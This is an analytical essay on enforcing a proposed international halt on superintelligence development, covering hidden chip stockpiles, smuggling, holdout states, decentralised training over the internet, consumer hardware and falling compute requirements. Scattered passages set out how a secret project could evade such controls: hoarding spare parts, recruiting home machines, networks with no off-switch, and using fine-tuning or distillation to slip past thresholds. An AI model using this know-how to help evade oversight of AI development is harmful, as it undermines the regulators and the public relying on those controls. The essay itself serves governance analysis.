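New chips will soon far outnumber old ones. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 10,000 hidden H100s will fall from 0.05 per cent of the total to 0.003 per cent in three years. They will still perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so Scher and colleagues count unmonitored chips in absolute numbers.

That reasoning is convincing if a single system trained on the hidden chips could cause a catastrophe by itself, but weaker if the danger depends on how powerful that system is relative to others. A guardian superintelligence with a million times the computing power of a secret project might be able to contain whatever the project built. The MIRI draft provides no such protection, because its members agree not to use their much larger stock of chips to train anything more capable.

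New production also matters because some of it could escape control. If 1 per cent of the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents now added each month did so, the hidden stock would grow by 30,000 a month.

### How long a stockpile lasts

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement, expects the stock of chips in countries outside the agreement to dwindle as chips break down and become obsolete, but it gives no failure rate. Meta published one of the few detailed records of chip failures after training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. In 54 days, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training about 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of these chips in a year. Many such faults are temporary, so the actual loss rate was probably lower, although older chips might fail more often.

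If 9 per cent of chips failed each year and none were replaced, a stockpile of 10,000 H100s would still have about 6,200 working after five years, and would have performed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Even if a quarter of the remaining chips failed each year, the five-year total would be about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the three-month run on 100,000 chips. Wear would eventually disable the stockpile, but probably too late to prevent a dangerous training run.

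The owner would also need spare cables, power supplies and network switches. Buying them openly could attract attention, so a careful hoarder would buy extra at the start and take parts from broken servers. Spare chips kept switched off would avoid most of the wear from use.

Electricity is unlikely to be the limit. A 10-megawatt site uses about 88 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $7 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 10,000 chips would have cost about $310 million at 2025 prices.

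Old chips would remain useful to a secret project because they perform as many operations as they did when new, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same number. Obsolescence matters to a cloud company because its customers can get cheaper computation elsewhere, but a secret project doesn't face that competition.

### Would expected controls encourage hoarding?

Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might buy chips beforehand to keep an unmonitored reserve. There is some evidence that buyers react to approaching deadlines. In March 2025, two months before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, 366 per cent more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware linked the surge to purchases ahead of the rule, but also asked whether Malaysia was building its own cloud industry or passing chips on to other countries.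 Demand for AI hardware was rising quickly anyway, so we can't tell from this figure how much was hoarding.

Restrictions increase smuggling as well as early buying. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because new controls made it more profitable. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips during the three months of the H20 restrictions.

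A long gap between announcing a ban and enforcing it would therefore be dangerous. Negotiations could give owners a year or more of warning, on top of the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for declaring chips. If governments required factories and server makers to register every new chip, starting before negotiations began, buyers could still stockpile, but inspectors would know whom to ask about missing chips.

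### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. Any lasting halt therefore has to deal with countries outside it.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition could contain countries that stay out by controlling chips, factories and cloud access. Members would not sell these countries AI chips or the machines for making them. Inspectors would check how members' own clusters were used, to prevent outsiders from renting them for a forbidden run. Members would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere. Countries that joined would get supervised computing power for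 permitted uses, while those outside would face import bans on their AI services. The coalition would use the draft's sanctions and strikes only if an outside project came close to superintelligence.

The plan is most persuasive for a country with few chips, which would need many years to replace the supply chain. But since 2022 about 18 per cent of new AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If they hold the same share of the March 2026 stock, they have 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and a project with 10,000 H100s would use less than 0.3 per cent of that. The MIRI team accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips must join, and expects their dependence on American or Chinese trade to persuade them. Barnett thinks a coalition could manage a few holdouts through pressure or the threat of force, but not if they had enough untracked hardware.

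Nuclear history gives this argument only limited support. The MIRI team cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered severe sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear programme has been repeatedly sabotaged. North Korea built the weapons anyway. Iran's case is more encouraging, but other countries attacked its programme as well as denying it supplies.

A member that leaves could be more dangerous than a country that never joined, because it may already have large clusters. The draft would require it to spend 12 months helping to neutralise them. A government leaving to build a superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate, and with large clusters it could exceed the draft's limit within hours.

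## Could gaming cards, personal computers and phones replace data centres?

In theory, the world's private devices can do about as much arithmetic as all the AI chips that existed in March 2026. Hardly any of that capacity can be used to train a large model, because most devices have little memory, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. Even so, several groups have trained models over the internet, and the largest run used about half the computation that MIRI's draft agreement would allow. Private machines are more useful for running already-trained models.

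### How much computing power people own

Desktop PCs probably contain about 200 million graphics cards. In *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, Peddie forecasts a slight decline to 193 million in 2030. Most PCs rely on weaker graphics processors built into their main chip. Jon Peddie Research's *3Q25 GPU Shipments Up 2.5% as Data Center GPUs Surge 145%* (2025) forecasts that only a quarter of PCs will have a separate one in the next few years. The firm later forecast 2.87 billion PC graphics processors of all kinds by 2029, according to GfxSpeak's *JPR releases is fourth-quarter 2025 Market Watch report*.

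Sony had shipped 95.3 million PlayStation 5 consoles by the end of June 2026, according to Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 95.3 million* (2026). ComCom's *Smartphone market* (2026) cites an Ericsson estimate of more than 7.4 billion smartphone contracts. The number of phones is somewhat lower because some people have two contracts.

| Devices | Number | Assumed average speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | H100-equivalents |
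|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop graphics cards | 200 million | 30 | 6 million |
| PlayStation 5 consoles | 95 million | 20 | 2 million |
| Other PC graphics processors | 2.4 billion | 2 | 5 million |
| Smartphones | 7.4 billion | 1 | 7 million |

The total is about 20 million H100-equivalents. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because the speeds are guessed averages across many devices, including many old and cheap ones.

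### One device compared with an H100

The next table uses manufacturers' figures for the H100, the gaming card and the console, and typical values for the laptop and phone.

| Device | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 50 GB/s between servers |
| RTX 5090, a top gaming card | 210 | 32 GB | 1,790 GB/s | 0.0075 GB/s |
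| PlayStation 5 | 20 | 16 GB | 450 GB/s | 0.0075 GB/s |
| Laptop without a gaming card | 5 to 10 | 16 GB | 100 GB/s | 0.0075 GB/s |
| Good phone | 4 | 8 GB | 70 GB/s | 0.0075 GB/s or less |

Of the three, gaming cards come closest to data-centre chips in arithmetic speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. The RTX 5090 has between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's speed, depending on how precisely it adds up its results.

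Memory is a bigger obstacle. A machine that trains a model has to store the model's parameters (its weights), the latest corrections to them and running averages of earlier corrections. Together these take about 16 bytes per parameter with a common training method. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so training a single copy takes 10.7 terabytes, the combined memory of about 134 H100s or 335 RTX 5090s. A phone with 8 GB could train a model of at most half a billion parameters, even if it used all its memory for training.

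Most people's graphics cards have much less memory than an RTX 5090. In July 2026, 25.9 per cent of users in a survey by the games platform Steam had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3 per cent had 8 GB, according to PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec*. HotHardware suspects that many of the 16 GB machines have a built-in graphics processor that shares the main memory, rather than a 16 GB card. Only 2.4 per cent of users had the most common card sold with 16 GB, and some versions of that card have 8 GB.

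The widest gap is in communication. Machines that train one model together normally exchange their corrections after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3 on home connections that upload 60 megabits per second:

2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

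The factor of two covers sending and receiving. Training takes about 235,000 steps, so the run would last 5,000 years. Faster graphics cards would not shorten it.

### How separate machines train one model

Decentralised training gets round this by making the machines exchange far less data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the term only for projects that pool hardware from many contributors, not for a company that spreads a training run over its own data centres, though both use similar methods.

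The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each trains its copy alone for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, and then calculates how much each weight has changed. The participants exchange these changes, average them and apply the average to the shared model. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three machines move it to 0.53, 0.47 and 0.56. The changes are +0.03, −0.03 and +0.06, which average +0.02, so all three machines continue from 0.52.

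Participants also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each. Each change sent took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, which reduced a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The machines kept a record of what they had left out and added it to later rounds. They also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, which together with the compression cut the data sent by a factor of about 4,400 compared with a full exchange at every step. A typical round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

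DiLoCo still requires each participant to hold the whole model, so home computers can't train large ones. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how the company Pluralis got round this. It cut a model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine one. A batch of text goes through one machine per stage, and the corrections come back along the same path. Without compression, each handover would take more than three seconds on a 200-megabit connection, so Pluralis designed the model to let machines send a hundredth of the data with no further loss. Several machines hold copies of the same stage, and they average 5 per cent of its weights every 20 steps.

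Larger models suit this arrangement better. Doubling the width of a model's layers gives the machines about four times as much calculation to do but only twice as much data to pass on, so they spend less of their time waiting.

### What is lost as machines multiply

Copies that train alone drift apart, and averaging cancels some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight did as much harm as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, then

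extra computation needed = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of copies)

This gives 2.5 times as much computation for 100 copies and 6 times for 10,000. It is a long extrapolation from eight copies, and nobody has tested it with thousands.

The Pluralis run had the same problem on a small scale. The last stage was slower than the others and held up the whole model, but the team decided against adding machines to it because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning. The network processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. But it handled unreliable participants well. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, and when many left at once, the model recovered within a few thousand steps.

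### Folding@home and the largest training runs

People often cite Folding@home as proof that volunteers can assemble a supercomputer. The project simulates how proteins move, and grew suddenly in early 2020 when people wanted to help with coronavirus research. Epoch AI puts its peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives half that figure, probably because the operations can be counted in two ways. Kryś and colleagues calculate that about 280,000 graphics processors supplied 94 per cent of the speed, although ordinary processors far outnumbered them.

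At the higher figure, a network of that speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. But Folding@home had a much easier job, because each volunteer's computer worked on a separate piece of simulation and needed nothing from the others until it sent back a result. A slow or missing machine delayed only its own piece. Kryś and colleagues therefore warn against using Folding@home's speed to measure what volunteers could do for AI.

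Actual training runs over the internet have been much smaller. The table compares three of them with Marin, an open academic project that uses data-centre hardware. The figure for Covenant-72B comes from a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token (a word or part of a word).

| Run | Hardware | Parameters | Training FLOP | Compared with MIRI's limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
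| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 100 machines at a time, many with gaming cards | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Marin (2026, planned total) | 11 data-centre racks with 72 chips each | 535 billion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 270% |

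Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest decentralised training run to date. The model scores 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Anyone could join without permission, but each participant needed a data-centre server with eight B200 chips. That is about 18 H100-equivalents, so every participant would have had to declare its hardware under the MIRI draft. The run is good evidence that ordinary internet connections are fast enough for decentralised training, but it provides little evidence about home computers.

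Pluralis-8B is the better test of those. Of the 330 machines that outsiders contributed, 55 per cent used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards and the rest used professional cards. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and a 200-megabit connection, which most gamers don't have. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages on its own machines, which provided 30 per cent of the network's speed, and placed four more of its machines in each of the other stages.

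The run's 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, spread over 40 days, come to about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per second. MIRI assumes that 16 H100s, or two servers, could do 1.6 × 10^16, and the draft agreement would let anyone run that many privately. So a company with specialist engineers and machines from all over the world achieved a little more than half the computing speed that the agreement would allow anyone. At that rate, the run would need three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

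Data-centre projects with modest means can do far more computation. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a run on chips paid for by a charitable foundation. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned run at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months, nearly six times as much as Covenant-72B.

### How far could decentralised training grow?

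The computation used by the largest decentralised projects grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The computation used for frontier training grew about fivefold a year and was still roughly 1,000 times larger. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch thinks internet connections will not prevent this. Stronger compression would have let the INTELLECT-1 team train a model eight times larger, which would take 64 times as much computation because larger models also need more data. Exchanging updates while the machines keep training could multiply that by another four. Together, these methods would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, though nobody has combined them at that scale.

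Epoch doubts that anyone could gather enough hardware. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, comparable to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI data centre capable of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch concludes from these precedents that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably won't assemble frontier amounts of computation this decade. The two 2026 runs in the table are consistent with this forecast. Keeping up with a 20-fold yearly increase would have required a training run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Covenant-72B used a twentieth of that.

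Long, who works at Pluralis and so has a stake in the answer, agrees that volunteers are not enough but argues that payment would change this. Bitcoin mining drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, whereas the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin mining therefore shows how much equipment people will buy when they expect a return. But miners bought machines built for mining, and people who wanted to earn money from AI training would presumably buy specialised machines too, which would require new chips from the factories that a blocker can control most easily.

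Suppose that 3 per cent of the 200 million desktop cards people already own meet Pluralis's requirements, and that one in a hundred of their owners joins. That makes 60,000 cards. If each has a peak speed of 200 trillion operations per second and the network achieves 24 per cent of the peak, as Pluralis did, they would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about four days. This would take an enormous leap in recruitment and engineering, since Pluralis heard from only 612 would-be contributors and capped the number at about 60 at a time. Even so, anyone enforcing the limit has to worry about decentralised training long before it can match the largest companies.

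Recruiting strangers is also hard to do in secret. The runs so far were public, and Pluralis admitted every machine through a single server that it controlled, so the authorities would have known whom to order to stop. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised, though the start-up Prime Intellect was aiming for it. They said developers recognised that such a network would have no off-switch and saw this as a problem, but had no clear solution. The same methods could in principle join many small sites to escape a size limit, which is why the MIRI draft counts chips that work together over a network as one set.

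According to Ansari, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller raises a more fundamental objection. Mueller regards AI computing as "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

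A blocker could achieve something without controlling all computing hardware, although Mueller is right that no clear boundary separates AI hardware from the rest. Decentralised methods reduce the need for fast links between chips but, as Kryś and colleagues point out, not the number of chips a run needs. At present, controlling data centres and large servers would prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP. It would not reliably prevent a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Pluralis has already carried out without data centres or large servers. For runs between those sizes, the outcome depends on how many people would join the run.

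### Mining machines, supercomputers and old consoles

Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI because their chips can perform only one fixed calculation, which involves no floating-point arithmetic. A mine has a large power supply and cooling, though, so someone with AI chips could install them there. Miners of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, relied on graphics cards until September 2022. Those cards can train small models, but many are now old and have little memory.

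Scientific supercomputers are a more serious alternative. The five fastest machines on the June 2025 TOP500 list all use graphics processors, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). One of them, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100 and could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 hours on MIRI's assumptions. A blocker can treat these machines as part of the installed stock of AI chips. They are easy to find because their owners are mostly governments and research institutes that publish what they have. Checking what they are used for is harder, because a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run, and Ansari notes that electricity readings alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

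Ordinary cloud servers have plenty of memory and fast connections but slow processors. A recent server processor with built-in matrix units has roughly a tenth of an H100's peak speed, and older ones are much slower. A cloud company could train a model on thousands of these servers, but it would be very expensive and would require large buildings that inspectors can find.

In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory connected about 1,700 PlayStation 3s into a supercomputer to process radar images, because a console cost much less than comparable scientific hardware. The cluster reached about 500 trillion operations per second, half the 16-bit speed of one H100, though the consoles worked at higher precision. That same year Sony removed the feature that let owners install another operating system, so the laboratory could not use updated consoles as replacements. Today's consoles run only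 software that their makers approve. Using the world's PlayStation 5s for training would require Sony's help or a way to break its security on millions of machines.

### Running a finished model on private machines

A machine that only runs a model needs memory for just the weights and some working space. Owners can also round the weights to 4 bits each, usually with a small loss of quality. Together, these reduce the memory needed from 16 bytes per parameter to half a byte, plus the working space. The last two columns show how many devices it takes to hold the rounded weights alone.

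| Model size | Memory to train | Memory to run at 4 bits | H100s to run | 32 GB gaming cards to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 128 GB | 4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 1.1 TB | 35 GB | 1 | 2 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 10.7 TB | 336 GB | 5 | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 500 GB | 7 | 16 |

The smallest of these models fits on an ordinary laptop. Since 2025, the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, have had from several hundred billion to a trillion or more parameters. Running one takes a server with eight H100s or a very well-equipped personal computer. In 2025, for example, Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor could use, enough for DeepSeek-V3.

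Such a computer is fast enough because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 18.5 GB, and the Apple machine can read 819 GB of memory per second, so it could produce at most 44 tokens a second. In practice it would be slower, but still about as fast as a person reads.

The difference in arithmetic is even larger. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. An RTX 5090 running at half its speed could do that in under a second. Training the model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the same card 900 years.

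People without a large machine can also share the work. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* describes a network in which each participant loads part of a model and passes results to the next. The network handles models of up to 405 billion parameters and produces up to 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes nearly three minutes, which is tolerable for a chat but slow for an AI agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens during a task.

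Private machines can also help improve a finished model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developers adjust its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Machines generate the attempts by running the model, and they can do this separately, much as in Folding@home. More than 800 machines helped train INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and generating attempts took four times as much computation as adjusting the weights. The benefit is uncertain, since Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did slightly worse than the model it started from. If the method works better in future, someone could start from a strong open-weight model and skip the most expensive part of training.

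Private hardware mostly limits the number of copies of a model that someone can run. Running a strong model for millions of users, or as a workforce of thousands of agents, would still require the specialised chips that Kryś and colleagues expect to remain in centralised clusters. If the weights of a dangerous model became public, a blocker who controlled every data centre could keep it from running on that scale, but would need some control over private machines to stop individuals from running a few copies at home.

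## How fast does the hardware needed for a dangerous system shrink?

Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At any of these rates, a training limit that keeps dangerous systems out of reach today will eventually fail. How soon it fails depends on which estimate is right and on whether gains measured on very large models carry over to small machines.

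### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation it takes to reach a given capability. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach some test score and a new one needs 10^23, the gain is tenfold. More generally,

computation with the new method = C ÷ f(C)

where C is the computation the old method needed and f(C) is the gain. The gain is written as a function of C because it can differ between small and large training runs.

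Hardly anyone trains old and new methods side by side at full size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two substitutes, both based on models that companies have already released. The simpler one is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and fit a line to that computation over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025) gives an example from two Chinese models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher with about a tenth of that, which is equivalent to a 40-fold fall in the computation needed in a year.

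The other approach fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Its results depend on the model's assumptions. For example, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which Epoch AI admits is false.

The table shows how much the estimates differ. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

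| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Data and model size held fixed | 1.6-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, median | Models from 2023–2025 | 16-fold | – |
| Scher, weighted average | The same models | 60-fold | – |

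### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. The threefold figure, which the MIRI draft also uses, leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It also covers a period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the progress comes from better data, so the term "algorithmic" is not entirely accurate.

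The highest figure rests on thin data. Scher averaged nine score levels, one of which had under seven months of data and implied a 30,000-fold fall per year. Without that level, the weighted average drops from about 60-fold to 25-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. A commenter who called the method unreliable still expected a 13-fold fall over the following year on the same measure, which is well above threefold.

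Scher measures how quickly other developers match a score with less computation after someone has reached it. They have an advantage over the leader because they can train a small model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's ability with 3 per cent of the computation. Nobody can distil a dangerous system before one exists, so a blocker who prevents the first should expect slower progress than Scher's figures suggest. If one appears anywhere and outsiders can copy its answers, Scher's faster rates become relevant.

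### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from. They removed later improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. The researchers also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

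Its advantage therefore grows with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they can explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. This is a long extrapolation, from experiments of at most about 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23.

In a different small-scale test, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold, or only about 1.9-fold a year. The test left out reasoning training and companies' private methods, so the rate for a well-informed project would be higher.

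These results are good news for a blocker. They suggest that a project with a few machines has gained much less from past research than a company with a data centre.

### When would one gaming card be enough?

Suppose that a dangerous system needs 10^26 FLOP today. At 30 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, an RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, so the project needs 50,000 cards for a year. The time until one card can do the job in a year is

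years = log(50,000) ÷ log(yearly fall)

The table adds two easier targets: the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is what 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could do in a year. The second figure uses MIRI's assumption that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which is more generous than the assumption for the gaming card.

| Yearly fall | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one card is enough |
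|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 7.3 | 8.4 | 17 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The starting figure of 10^26 is illustrative, because nobody knows the real one. If it is ten times too low, the dates are later by two years at the 3-fold rate, one year at 10-fold and seven months at 60-fold. If it is ten times too high, they are earlier by the same amounts.

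The calculation also counts only arithmetic and ignores memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the card's 32 GB of memory limits it to training a model of 2 billion parameters, about 0.3 per cent of the size of DeepSeek-V3. A dangerous system might never fit in a model that small. Memory is a weaker objection to the middle column, because sixteen H100s could train a model of about 80 billion parameters.

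The rate may not stay constant either. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. A pseudonymous critic, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was applying two years of delayed research to larger training runs. If so, the acceleration is partly a one-off, but it also shows that old research can keep producing gains after research has stopped.

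The most doubtful assumption is that algorithmic progress would continue if nobody could run large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that yields a 2-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 1,000-fold gain at 10^25. Researchers confined to small runs might discard it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of spending on computation, so slower growth in computing power also slows algorithmic progress.

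Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and the size of their runs barely changes in that time. That argument applies to companies that keep their large clusters, and is weaker under a treaty that cuts the largest permitted run a hundredfold.

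The last column of the table is therefore the least reliable, since it applies rates measured on large models to a machine 50,000 times too small for them. For the first column, the hardware has to shrink only a hundredfold, which is within the range of sizes that Scher studied. A blocker should take the possibility that a limit fails within two to four years more seriously than the possibility that someone trains an AGI on one gaming card in three years.

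### Getting round a limit on training

A fixed compute limit goes out of date even if everyone obeys it. Ansari criticises the EU's threshold for staying fixed while training runs grow, and cites a proposal to raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Raising it makes sense for a regulator who wants to single out the largest models. Someone trying to stop a rival AGI has to lower the limit over time, because a training run of any given size produces a more capable system each year.

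Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times as much training. A limit on training does not cover this extra computation. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of it might be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

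Developers can also get a more capable system by modifying an existing model. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft addresses this with a lower cap on further training of old models. Ansari lists fine-tuning and distillation among the ways developers could get round existing thresholds unnoticed.

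Pachocki suggests basing limits on pretraining loss instead. This limit would not go out of date as methods improved, because it measures the result of training rather than the computation used. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so the limit would miss the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

### Could an AGI work more like a brain?

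An entirely new method could need far less computation than any trend predicts. The human brain is the usual evidence that this is possible. Joseph Carlsmith estimated its computing power in 2020 in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts signals between brain cells:

10^14 to 10^15 connections × 0.1 to 1 signal per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

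Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10^21. An H100 chip reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second would have performed about 10^24 FLOP, which is the MIRI draft's limit. Carlsmith's range for the signal-counting method puts that total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

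Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that much of human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that researchers have not yet worked out, and that someone will eventually use it to build AGI. He thinks a programmer who understood the algorithm would not need to simulate individual cells, and that the resulting AGI could run on modest hardware, perhaps a single gaming graphics card. If he is right, controlling data centres would do little to stop it.

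One reply is that efficient hardware is useless without the right software, which Carlsmith warned might be very hard to create. The brain proves that such an algorithm exists, but not that anyone is close to finding it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, and developers might have to repeat part of that search at enormous cost. Byrnes's side can answer that the genome is too small to contain most of what an adult knows, so adults must learn most of it.

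Storing 10^14 connections at one byte each would also take the memory of about 3,000 gaming cards, although a digital version might store the same knowledge more compactly. Finding the algorithm might take large experiments, as showing the Transformer's full advantage did. In that case, hardware controls would delay the discovery but offer little protection once someone published it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

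Inference hardware matters more once a trained model can help find better algorithms, because anyone who runs the model can then reduce the computation that the next system needs without doing a forbidden training run.

The best public evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

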